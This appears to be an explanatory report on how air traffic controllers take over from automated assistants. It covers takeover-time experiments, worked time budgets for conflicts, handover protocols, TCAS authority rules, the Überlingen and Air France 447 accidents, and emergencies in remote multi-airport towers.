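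Students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. A one-point rise in fatigue made success 1.4 times less likely. Higher trust in the automation was associated with better performance, but an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had linked growing trust to slower responses, so trust is a poor predictor of who will take over well.

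This experiment is good evidence that the kind of automation affects response time, because students were randomly assigned to the versions. The measured times are less likely to apply to a real control room, because the participants were students and their software failed on one conflict in five. A real assistant should fail far less often, which could make its failures more surprising. The students also had to notice each failure on their own, so the result applies to silent failures and not to an assistant that alerts the controller to its limits.

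*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a simulation with heavier traffic, averaging more than fifteen aircraft in the sector, with up to three conflicts at once. It has three eight-minute phases. The first provides high automation, including a program that slightly adjusts aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts. The second provides the tools of a present-day workstation. In the third, the high automation returns but malfunctions. The change to ordinary tools resembles a supervisor switching off an assistant, and the malfunction resembles a fault during a busy period. Because the phases follow a fixed order, fatigue or practice could explain part of any difference between them.

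Controllers can also miss a conflict when the automation works. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied cases over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow even though the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's possible conflicts may leave controllers less time for their own search. Data from real incidents are valuable, but they can't be used to estimate how many other incidents the tool prevented.

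### Building the picture from nothing

The people in these experiments could see the traffic before the automation failed. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, describes a May 2015 NASA simulation in which eight retired en-route controllers worked a sector. In some runs, the radar display stayed blank until software predicted a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the conflicting aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to keep them apart. In other runs, the same controllers watched the traffic throughout and found conflicts themselves. The sector held up to 18 aircraft at normal traffic levels and 22 at the higher level.

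In the hour-long runs with a blank screen, the controllers took 45 seconds on average from the software's detection of a conflict to a clearance that resolved it. They did this within 30 seconds in 51% of cases, so the other cases must have averaged at least a minute.

The controllers who could see the traffic throughout took longer, 68 seconds on average, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. This is surprising, because they were timed only from when they had recognised the conflict and pressed a key. Perhaps a controller who finds a conflict early sees no need to hurry. Mercer and colleagues suggest that the harder manual work was more tiring over an hour. When the analysis included shorter runs, controllers did worse after a blank screen, issuing a clearance within 30 seconds in 49% of cases, compared with 59% when they had watched the traffic.

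The controllers answered questions about the traffic with about the same accuracy in both conditions, but took roughly a second longer with the blank screen. They could therefore rebuild a usable picture quickly, but they knew the sector, expected a conflict whenever traffic appeared, and had a display that indicated the aircraft involved. In a sudden takeover, the controller may be busy with something else and face several problems at once. Forty-five seconds is therefore probably optimistic for an unexpected takeover of a busy sector. It may be too long for a tower emergency with one obvious remedy.

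Few direct measurements exist of how long a relieving controller needs to form the traffic picture at a shift change, even though controllers relieve each other every day. The time is also hard to define, because the incoming controller can watch the traffic and listen to the radio before accepting responsibility, and so does much of the learning before the official handover.

Transfers of single aircraft between sectors are easier to time. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), cites earlier research in which controllers took an average of 26 seconds to accept an aircraft. Controllers who offered one waited an average of 41 seconds for an answer. Both standard deviations were larger than the averages, so some waits were very long. These times probably depend more on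 how busy the receiving controller was than on how long it took to understand one more aircraft, but they still suggest that a colleague may not be able to help immediately.

### The time budget

A takeover works only if the whole response fits into the time available:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + response of pilot and aircraft < time left**

DLR is developing a digital controller for high-altitude traffic, and Diedrich uses published averages to estimate how long a human controller would need to take over from it and resolve a conflict. The estimate includes 3.1 seconds for the human to react to an alarm, 2 to decide and 10.85 to speak to the aircraft. It takes another 151.3 seconds for the pilot to respond, the aircraft to manoeuvre and the display to show that the manoeuvre is complete, which brings the total to about 167 seconds. Diedrich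 also wants the manoeuvre to be over before the existing conflict alert would sound, which can be up to two minutes before a conflict. The digital controller should therefore begin the handover 287 seconds, or almost five minutes, before the conflict.

Diedrich presents this as a theoretical estimate that still needs validation. The thesis lists gathering information as one of the controller's steps but includes no time for it. If NASA's 45 seconds replaces the five seconds for reacting and deciding, the total rises to 207 seconds and the recommended warning to 327 seconds.

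Those are generous allowances, and some emergencies leave much less time. Suppose a van stops on the runway and the assistant sounds an alarm when an approaching aircraft is 4 nautical miles away, flying at 140 knots. The aircraft will reach the runway in 4 ÷ 140 × 3,600 = 103 seconds, and the controller has to tell the pilot to go around. A short instruction takes about 4 seconds, and an aircraft set up for landing needs 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing, according to figures in Diedrich's thesis. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the response takes about 15 seconds after the instruction.

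In the second example, two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same altitude, 35 miles apart, at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute, so they will be within 5 miles of each other in two minutes. The controller tells one of them to descend a thousand feet. The radio call takes about 11 seconds, and the start of an altitude change appears on the display about 17 seconds later. At an assumed 1,500 feet a minute, the descent takes another 40 seconds.

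| | Controller already following the traffic | Average with a blank screen | Slower half with a blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, understand and decide | 5 s | 45 s | 60 s |
| Landing aircraft: total with call and response | 24 s | 64 s | 79 s |
| Time to spare out of 103 s | 79 s | 39 s | 24 s |
| Head-on airliners: total with call and response | 73 s | 113 s | 128 s |
| Time to spare out of 120 s | 47 s | 7 s | 8 s too late |

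All three controllers can order a go-around in time if the alarm comes when the aircraft is four miles out. At two miles, 51 seconds remain, and only the controller who was already following the traffic has enough time. The average controller from the blank-screen trial needs the alarm by about 2.5 miles, and the slower half by just over 3. In clear weather the pilot may see the van and go around without an instruction, but in fog the controller's call may be the only protection.

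The head-on case leaves only seven seconds to spare, so a controller slowed by the 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found with the more automated software would be too late. At 1,000 feet a minute, the descent would take 20 seconds longer and the average controller would also be too late. Airliners carry a separate collision-avoidance system that can instruct the crews directly, but it is a last defence and a takeover plan shouldn't depend on it.

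A turn is harder to make in time. If one aircraft turns 30 degrees while the other flies straight on, the closest they come will be about 26% of their distance apart when the turn takes effect (the sine of half the angle). To stay 5 miles apart, they must still be 19.3 miles apart at that moment, so the turn must take effect within 63 seconds of the start. If both turn 30 degrees to their right, the closest they come is half their distance apart when the turns take effect, so 10 miles is enough and the turns can take effect as late as 100 seconds after the start.

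According to the figures in Diedrich's thesis, the average heading change takes 69 seconds from the end of the instruction to completion. A controller who is already following the traffic would need 5 + 11 + 69 = 85 seconds to turn one aircraft, which is too late. Turning both requires a second radio call and takes 96 seconds in total, but the deadline is later when both aircraft turn, and the controller just meets it. The average blank-screen controller needs 136 seconds and misses it. A 30-degree turn may be quicker than the average, which includes larger turns. Even so, an assistant that hands back only one of two conflicting aircraft may prevent the controller from turning both, which is the remedy that works.

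All these sums use average times, so a plan that only just fits them will often fail. The standard deviation for a heading change is 43.5 seconds, so a turn one standard deviation slower than average takes 113 seconds instead of 69. Without an alarm, noticing the failure could take longer than all the other steps combined. A safe plan would allow for slow controllers and slow aircraft, and would specify how the controller will learn of the failure.

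### Shortening the takeover

The time a controller needs to understand the traffic is the easiest part of the time budget to shorten, because radio calls and aircraft can't get much faster. One way is to keep the controller involved before anything goes wrong. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation for this purpose, in which the person and the computer share a task. The clearest figure for the benefit is the 12 seconds in the Australian experiment, though the students with less automation also raised more false alarms.

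Another method leaves the automation in place and asks the controller about the traffic. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder put a window beside the radar screen that shows a yes-or-no question and a bar for the time left to answer. The window also counts right and wrong answers, to motivate the controller. A good question would make the controller look at aircraft that the assistant is handling, such as the turboprop before it joins the queue for the runway.

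But questions also interrupt the controller's work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* that interruptions lowered situation awareness among 44 new graduates preparing for air traffic control work. In a second experiment with 80 graduates, the harm depended on whether the task was visual or auditory. A question is therefore more likely to help in a quiet period than while the controller is resolving a conflict.

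Showing the assistant's plan could save time because the controller wouldn't have to work out what it was doing. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, propose a display that shows the automation's state, its proposed actions and who is responsible for what, with brief reasons. They held workshops with expert controllers on when control should change hands and how far ahead the display should look. The workshops can show what controllers would accept, but they can't show how many seconds the display would save.

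Diedrich tested prototype displays with aviation experts in a workshop and an online questionnaire. The experts wanted the display to name the other aircraft in a conflict, and they wanted the assistant to hand over both aircraft at once. They saw no advantage in dividing control of one aircraft between the controller and the assistant. Only eight people took part. Half of them said they needed to see more of the surrounding traffic, and three pointed out that the prototypes differed in several respects, so it was hard to tell which feature they liked.

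The revised design also offers a solution that the controller can accept with one click. This could shorten the decision, but the solution comes from an assistant that has just reached its limits. Diedrich therefore requires the solution to be unambiguous and free of other conflicts. A controller who has to check both conditions from scratch will save little time.

An earlier warning gives the controller more time to take over. The experts liked a countdown, which would let a controller finish a radio call first. One of Diedrich's first designs for a partial failure gave five seconds' warning before all the software's aircraft passed to the controller. The revised version gives up to 30 seconds and shows how old the failed component's information is. Even 30 seconds is less than the average in NASA's trial, but a still earlier warning would usually mean more false alarms.

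The most promising measure is to leave the traffic in a state that stays safe for some minutes without further instructions. EUROCONTROL designed ARGOS to do this. According to Diedrich, if an aircraft loses its data link or fails to carry out a clearance within two minutes, the traffic should remain safe for a certain period while the controller comes back into the loop. The length of that period is crucial, because in 45 seconds the average controller from NASA's trial would only have issued a clearance, and the aircraft would still have to respond. The evidence for this measure so far is mostly the logic of the design, but that logic is strong, because more time helps both fast and slow controllers.

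Giving the controller more time is easier at high altitude than near a runway, where aircraft have to converge. A tower can still gain time by spacing arrivals farther apart. At 140 knots, each extra mile between arrivals gives the controller another 26 seconds, but increasing the spacing from five miles to six cuts the maximum from 28 arrivals an hour to 23.

### The attention that automation frees

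The case against automation is weaker than the failure experiments alone suggest. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did better with a reliable tool, and these tools are reliable most of the time. In NASA's trial, controllers with the blank screen rated their workload in normal traffic at 1.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.5 when they also had to find the conflicts. Those with the blank screen showed no clear delay in resolving conflicts. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared manual, interactive and fully automated conflict resolution at one, two and three times current traffic, and found significant safety benefits from the automation.

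A lower workload might even help controllers take over. The Australian students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload rose. A tired controller who has done everything by hand for an hour isn't necessarily better prepared than a rested one who has been monitoring. If an assistant handles a student pilot's routine calls, the controller may have more time to watch the turboprop.

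This depends on how the freed attention is used. If managers use it to put more aircraft in the sector, the controller may be as busy as before and have much more to take over when the assistant fails. Diedrich raises this problem for a complete failure of the digital controller, when one person would have to make up for all the capacity the software had added. At 11 seconds a call, speaking once to each of 18 aircraft takes more than three minutes. With three times as many aircraft, it takes almost ten, even if no pilot replies and nothing else goes wrong. The kinds of display and warning described here would not make that takeover feasible, so the number of aircraft has to stay within what a person could handle after a failure.

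## Who is in charge during the transfer

Even a controller with few aircraft and plenty of time can't take over properly if two parties are giving instructions, or if nobody is. Suppose the sequencing assistant hands the turboprop back to the controller but keeps sending speed instructions by data link. The crew slows down as the controller asked, then follows the software's instruction to speed up, and arrives at a time that fits neither plan. Or suppose the assistant withdraws and the controller misses the message. The turboprop flies on towards a runway that the student may still be using, and nobody is working out which aircraft should land first.

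It is usually easier to notice that two parties are in control than that nobody is. The turboprop's crew can ask which of two instructions to follow, and a controller can hear a colleague on the same frequency. If nobody is in control, the frequency is silent, as it is in any quiet period. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 left the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet near Miami while they worked on a faulty landing gear light. One of them probably nudged the control column, which switched off the altitude hold. Nobody was watching the altitude because the crew thought the autopilot was holding it, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people.

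### The parts of a sound transfer

Pilots guard against both errors with a short exchange. One says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". Many instructors teach the first pilot to then repeat "you have control" to confirm. The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, so someone is always at the controls.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes a clear handover of control on a Boeing 757 cargo flight on 1 July 2002. At 21:34:30 the copilot, who was flying, handed the aircraft to the captain so he could go to the lavatory. The captain confirmed a second later with the words "OK, taking over", according to the BFU's transcript of the cockpit recording. The exchange made clear who was in charge, but it couldn't ensure that one person would be able to handle the work alone. Eleven seconds later a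 collision warning sounded, and the captain had to both fly the aircraft and work the radio until the copilot returned.

Controllers have more to pass on than pilots do, because they must describe many aircraft and the instructions those aircraft have yet to carry out. In the United States, a standing order sets out four steps for one controller to relieve another. The incoming controller first studies the displays and listens to the radio without speaking. The outgoing controller then gives a briefing from a checklist, which covers faulty equipment, weather and runway closures as well as the traffic. Next, the incoming controller states that they have taken over. Finally, the outgoing controller stays for a while to look for anything the briefing left out, such as a nervous student pilot or a slow van. A German experiment on remote towers also used a handover checklist.

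EASA recommends a similar sequence, partly by telephone, for moving the service from a conventional tower to a remote one. In the first phase, the conventional tower is in control. The second phase begins when the remote controller calls to say they can take over and the conventional tower acknowledges this. The remote tower now receives the airport's data as well, but the conventional tower still controls the traffic. Once all the information has arrived and the technical work is complete, the remote controller accepts responsibility, which starts the third phase. The conventional tower then informs the emergency services, the airport and neighbouring control units. EASA wants it to remain possible to return control to the conventional tower throughout the process and for some time afterwards.

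These routines contain six useful parts: a declaration of readiness, a briefing, a spoken acceptance, a single moment at which authority passes, notice to everyone else involved, and a way to reverse the transfer. The declaration has to come from the incoming controller, because only they know whether they understand the traffic situation. The acceptance has to be audible because silence could mean either agreement or a dead telephone line. Authority should pass at a single moment so that exactly one person answers a pilot who calls during the transfer. The transfer has to be reversible because some faults in a new facility appear only when it is handling real traffic.

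EASA's outline doesn't cover what should happen if the telephone line fails just as the remote controller accepts. The remote controller believes the transfer is complete, but the controller in the conventional tower has heard nothing and carries on, so both are in control. If the remote controller waits for a confirmation instead, losing that message could leave nobody in control. Adding more confirmations doesn't help, because the last one can still be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. A sensible default is for the conventional tower to keep control until its controller hears the acceptance. At worst, two controllers are then in control, and they soon hear each other on the radio. A switch that lets only one tower transmit would be safer still, provided that it can't fail in a way that stops both from transmitting.

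An automated assistant that has reached its limits but still works could follow most of this routine. It would show its alert and its list of outstanding instructions, wait for the controller to accept with a key press, and then immediately stop sending instructions. An assistant that has crashed can't wait for an answer, so the controller is in charge of the traffic from the moment it stops, even if they aren't ready. The list of instructions therefore has to be stored where a crash can't erase it. This is an inference from routines designed for people, and it is much weaker for a crash than for an orderly withdrawal.

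### When pilots follow a machine instead of the controller

The clearest existing rule on authority between automation and people concerns TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried by airliners. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each one will come closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point, which means the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

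The current procedures of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller "shall not attempt to modify the aircraft flight path" until the crew reports "clear of conflict". The controller may still tell the crew where other traffic is.

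The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from any others its manoeuvre directly affects, and doesn't regain this responsibility as soon as the conflict ends. Suppose an airliner cleared to 36,000 feet has descended to 35,400 when its crew reports "clear of conflict". The controller may now give it instructions again, but becomes responsible for its separation only after one of two exchanges. In the first, the crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance and the controller acknowledges. In the second, the crew reports that the aircraft is returning to its clearance, and the controller acknowledges and assigns a different altitude, perhaps 35,000 feet, which the crew accepts.

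The machine has priority because it is better suited to this one task. It uses fresh data and can coordinate with the other aircraft, whereas a controller has to see the problem, choose a solution and give the instruction by radio. In Zurich in 2002, the controllers' radar updated only every 12 seconds. Two airliners crossing at right angles can come more than two miles closer in that time.

The rule does little to help a tower controller with a runway conflict. According to the aircraft manual quoted by the BFU, TCAS issues no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft reaches that height about 2.8 miles from the runway. At 120 knots, the turboprop would lack this protection for the last 85 seconds before touchdown. A van also has no transponder signal that would trigger an advisory.

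### The Überlingen collision

A mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 strongly influenced ICAO's current wording. At 21:35:32 UTC, a Boeing whose copilot had left his seat collided with a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both flights.

Two controllers were on duty there that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15. The BFU found that this was a long-standing practice and that managers tolerated it. The other controller was left with an assistant who had no authority to control traffic, and had to cover two workstations, one for the high-altitude traffic and one for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. The workstations used different radio frequencies and displayed the traffic at different scales. To speak to the Airbus, the controller had to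 roll a chair to the second workstation.

Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors at the time and had switched the radar to a fallback mode. The controller didn't know that this mode lacked the visual conflict alert, which would have given about two and a half minutes' warning of the collision. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off, and the backup telephone system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, while the two other aircraft converged at 36,000 feet.

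| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers then try in vain to telephone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both aircraft receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The instruction ends just as TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
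| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the Zurich radar picture refreshes to show the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

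To keep the required distance with a normal rate of descent, the controller would have had to instruct the Tupolev's crew by 21:33:49, a minute before the actual instruction. The late instruction still gave the crew a way to avoid a collision, and they were already starting to descend when TCAS issued a climb command. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the contradiction. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the TCAS command, the controller repeated the instruction, which seemed to confirm that descending was right.

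Either authority could have prevented the collision on its own. According to the BFU, EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. But the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, and both aircraft descended. This is the strongest evidence for a rule that only one authority is in force at a time, even if the other also has a good solution.

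The rules in 2002 didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. ICAO's text for pilots let them use their "best judgement" in a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. Its crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU thinks they would probably have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

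ICAO already had a rule that controllers should not interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre, but controllers relied on pilots to tell them about the manoeuvre. The Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, partly because the frequency was busy, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the report. TCAS could have sent the information to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function. So authority had passed to the pilots without the controller knowing.

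The handovers inside the control room were poor too. The supervisor who went home at about 21:00 mentioned the technical work only in general terms. Neither controller had read the written notices, which in any case didn't explain the loss of the visual alert. A system manager and a coordinator were in the room and might have helped, but nobody had told the controller what they were there for. The controller had also taken on some of the supervisor's duties without training for them.

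Controllers also need to be told when a service returns. The direct telephone lines were working again at 21:34:37, and Karlsruhe's first call got through seven seconds later. The controller didn't answer. The BFU considers it very probable that this was partly because nobody had reported the lines as back in service. By then the controller was also busy with the conflict, so answering might not have changed the outcome.

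### What changed afterwards

In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures for pilots, requiring them to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. It later changed its procedures for controllers, barring them from giving new instructions from the time a pilot reports an advisory until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The conditions for returning responsibility to the controller have stayed essentially the same since 2002, as they were already precise and had played no part in the accident.

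The equipment also changed. In 2002, TCAS could already reverse an order, such as from "descend" to "climb", but the two aircraft did not meet the conditions for a reversal because they were descending almost level with each other. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that it would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Version 7.1 of the software includes improved reversal logic, and the European Union has required it since December 2015. Some control centres now also display resolution advisories automatically, so controllers no longer have to wait for a pilot to report them.

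Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. These problems were separate from the rule on advisories. A clear rule establishes when the controller should stop giving instructions, but it doesn't ensure that a second controller is present.

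### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows that a pilot can accept control correctly and still not be ready for it. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC, after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One of the copilots immediately said "I have the controls".

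That copilot then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At 02:10:50 the other copilot started calling for the captain. At 02:11:37 this copilot announced "controls to the left" and took over, but the first copilot took the controls back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings end at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

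In its final report of July 2012, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) concluded that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the correct procedure and never recognised the stall. It also found that the captain had left without giving clear instructions and that the copilots had not explicitly divided the tasks. The surprise of the disconnection contributed to the confusion, as did the lack of a clear display showing that the aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speeds, so the crew took control without the information a proper handover would have given them.

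The abrupt handover on Flight 447 doesn't explain the accident by itself. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar Airbuses, and the crews in those cases kept control. Flight 447's airspeed readings had also recovered after about a minute, before the captain returned. A sudden handover is therefore survivable if the person receiving control recognises the problem and has practised the response, but it leaves very little time for someone who hasn't.

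### From the cockpit to the control room

Pilots' experience applies only partly to controllers. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot controls one aircraft directly and feels the result within seconds, while a controller may take over a dozen aircraft and can influence them only by speaking to their crews one after another. If the controller's assistant stops, each crew can still keep its aircraft flying, look out of the window and question a strange instruction. The controller may therefore have more time than the pilots of Flight 447 did, but has a more complex situation to understand.

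Two parties can act at once during a transfer of air traffic control, just as two pilots can in a cockpit. The sidesticks on Air France Flight 447 were not mechanically linked, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing. Similarly, a controller who listens only to the radio will not hear instructions that an automated assistant sends by data link. In both settings, a display showing who has control helps only if people look at it under stress, so a spoken announcement is a good safeguard.

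Giving the machine priority carries over much less well to air traffic control. TCAS has a narrow task, it coordinates with the other aircraft's system, and its authority lasts only until the conflict ends. A sequencing assistant weighs runway use, weather, priorities and many aircraft, and may hand over because it can no longer do this reliably. A controller shouldn't follow its last recommendation just because pilots follow TCAS. Air traffic control could still borrow the form of the rule by defining which event starts the assistant's authority, which event ends it, and who must acknowledge the change.

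### Handing over all at once, gradually or not at all

A sudden handover can overwhelm the person taking control, although the moment of transfer is clear. A gradual one gives that person time, but makes it less obvious who is responsible for what. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) argue in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that current autopilots tend to hand over late and abruptly, after a fault has exceeded their abilities. They distinguish three alternatives: the pilot and autopilot can trade control, the pilot can supervise the autopilot and adjust it, or both can act on the controls together.

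One design for trading control between the autopilot and the pilot depends on how much control capacity the aircraft has left. Suppose a control surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 14. The remaining capacity is 1 − 14/20, or 30%. If damage makes the surface 20% less effective, the autopilot needs 14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 degrees for the same effect and has only 12.5% left. If the surface loses half its effectiveness, the autopilot would need 28 degrees, which is more than the surface can move. A pilot who watches the remaining capacity can take over before it reaches zero, instead of waiting for the autopilot to disconnect, when there may be none left.

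In the supervisory design, the autopilot keeps flying. The pilot assesses the damage and gives the autopilot two estimates to help it adapt. One of them lets the autopilot follow its commands less closely to save capacity. In simulator trials of both designs, Eraslan and colleagues found that the aircraft stayed closer to its intended path and kept more capacity in reserve. The participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 hours of experience and several university students, all specially trained for the task. The results support the principle, but we can't tell from a small, prepared group how ordinary crews would react to a surprise.

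A similar measure could help a controller. If a sequencing assistant can delay the turboprop by at most 40 seconds through slowing it down, and has already used 30, it has a quarter of its margin left. A display could show this margin shrinking before the assistant runs out of solutions. The controller could also stay in a supervisory role and tell the assistant to leave six miles between arrivals instead of five. Both ideas are adapted from aircraft controls and have not been tested on traffic. The second also requires the controller to diagnose the problem correctly, and it would be dangerous if the assistant were working from false data.

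Fully shared control looks less promising. In some cars and drones, the person and the automation both apply force to the same wheel or stick, and the person can override the automation by pushing harder. Eraslan and colleagues left this approach out of their trials because nobody had shown that it helps with severe faults. A controller and an automated assistant couldn't share control this way, because a flight crew can't combine an instruction to climb with one to descend.

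The best compromise is to pass on information gradually and authority all at once. Controllers already do this when one of them listens for a few minutes before taking over, and under EASA's protocol, the remote tower receives data before it takes control. An assistant with a two-stage alert could do the same, as long as authority passes only when the controller accepts it. If the assistant is still working properly, it could keep offering advice but stop sending instructions. If it may be faulty, the controller should be able to switch off the advice as well.

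If time runs out before the controller has accepted control, the assistant should continue with the simplest safe plan and repeat the alarm, as long as it can still keep the aircraft safely apart. If it can't, it should stop and make the loss of control unmistakable, because a controller who thinks the software is still working has no reason to act.

Returning control to the assistant after an emergency requires a separate transfer. If the assistant took over as soon as it restarted, it could send instructions based on traffic from before the failure. The controller should first check that the assistant has the current positions and clearances, then hand over control at a stated moment. Until then, the assistant can follow the traffic without sending anything to the pilots.

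## An emergency at one of several airports served by one person

In multiple mode, a controller handling an aircraft in distress at one airport is still responsible for the traffic at the others. Suppose one controller serves airports A, B and C from the same module. At 10:00 the pilot of a small twin-engined airliner reports an engine failure and expects to land at C at 10:12. At A, a student pilot is flying circuits and a turboprop is eight miles from the runway. At B, one aircraft is ready to depart and the next arrival is twenty minutes away.

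The controller has to ask the pilot how many people are on board and how much fuel is left, alert the fire service at C, warn the approach controller, and clear C's runway. Meanwhile, the turboprop will reach A's runway at 10:04, and the controller has to watch that landing and keep the student out of the way.

Even quiet airports are likely to have some traffic during an emergency elsewhere. If airports A and B each have 41 movements a day, spread randomly over 16 hours, they average 1.28 movements between them every 15 minutes. The chance of at least one movement at A or B during a 15-minute emergency at C is 1 − e^(−1.28), or about 72%. The chance of three or more is about 14%, and higher if the timetable bunches flights.

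EASA wants providers to have procedures for such an emergency and to train staff in them regularly. It suggests that the controller delay or stop traffic at the other airports, split the airports so that one module handles only the emergency, or ask another qualified person to help at the same module. The controller can also combine these responses.

### Stopping traffic at the other airports

Stopping traffic is the fastest response because it doesn't require a second person. One radio call keeps the departure at B on the ground, where it can wait an hour with no harm except the delay. Flights that haven't yet left for A or B are also easy to stop if someone telephones their departure airports.

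Aircraft already in the air are harder to stop. The turboprop is only four minutes from landing, and once it has landed it needs very little attention. If the controller instead sent it into a holding pattern, an oval path that usually takes about four minutes a lap, it would need an altitude, a time to expect its approach and more instructions later. So it's usually better to hold back aircraft that haven't started and let those that are nearly down land.

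Stopping everything at A and B could also harm traffic bound for C. If the damaged airliner blocks C's runway, the next arrivals there will have to divert, and A or B may be nearest. EASA suggests several measures to national authorities, including a requirement for an airport with an independent air traffic service within a certain distance. Such an airport could take the diverted flights without adding to the same controller's work.

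A flight information officer can't order pilots to wait, but EASA says officers can impose delays by coordinating with neighbouring air traffic units or the airport operator. At B, the officer could ask the operator to keep the departing aircraft at its stand. At A, the officer could ask the approach controller to hold the turboprop, if it is still in that controller's airspace. Each request takes a telephone call, which someone must answer, and that person must agree. The student is already in the circuit, so the officer can only explain that there is an emergency elsewhere and suggest landing.

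But an overloaded officer may be less dangerous than an overloaded controller, because pilots at an AFIS airport already decide for themselves how to stay clear of each other near the runway. If the officer is busy, those pilots lose information, whereas pilots at a controlled airport may be waiting for an instruction that doesn't come.

The tests that EASA relied on in 2023 combined only airports with the same kind of service, either control or flight information. EASA knew of no experience with mixing the two. In a mixed module, a person under stress would have to remember at which airport they could give orders.

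### Splitting the airports and merging them again

If the emergency lasts more than a few minutes, delays at A and B will grow, so the controller may need to split the airports, leaving C on its own module. The controller can either keep C and hand A and B to a colleague, or keep A and B and hand over C.

If the controller keeps the airport with the emergency and hands over the other two, the pilot in distress keeps talking to the same controller, but the controller has to brief a colleague on two airports during the emergency. Handing over the emergency airport takes only one briefing, but that briefing covers the most complicated traffic of the three, and the pilot may have to repeat information. Keeping the emergency airport is usually better when there are several minutes to spare. If the controller serves only two airports, either option takes one handover, and there is little reason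 to move the emergency.

Finding a qualified colleague can be hard, because European rules require controllers to have a separate licence endorsement for each airport they serve from a remote centre. EASA reports that, based on experience so far, a controller can safely maintain three of these endorsements at once. Suppose a centre serves 12 airports and each controller has endorsements for three of them, chosen at random. The chance that a free colleague can take airport A is 3 in 12, or 25%. Only 10 of the 220 possible sets of three airports include both A and B, so the chance that the colleague can take both is less than 5%.

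A centre can do much better by giving a group of controllers the same three airports. Anyone in the group can then take over from anyone else in it, but a free controller from another group cannot. The roster therefore has to keep someone from each group available.

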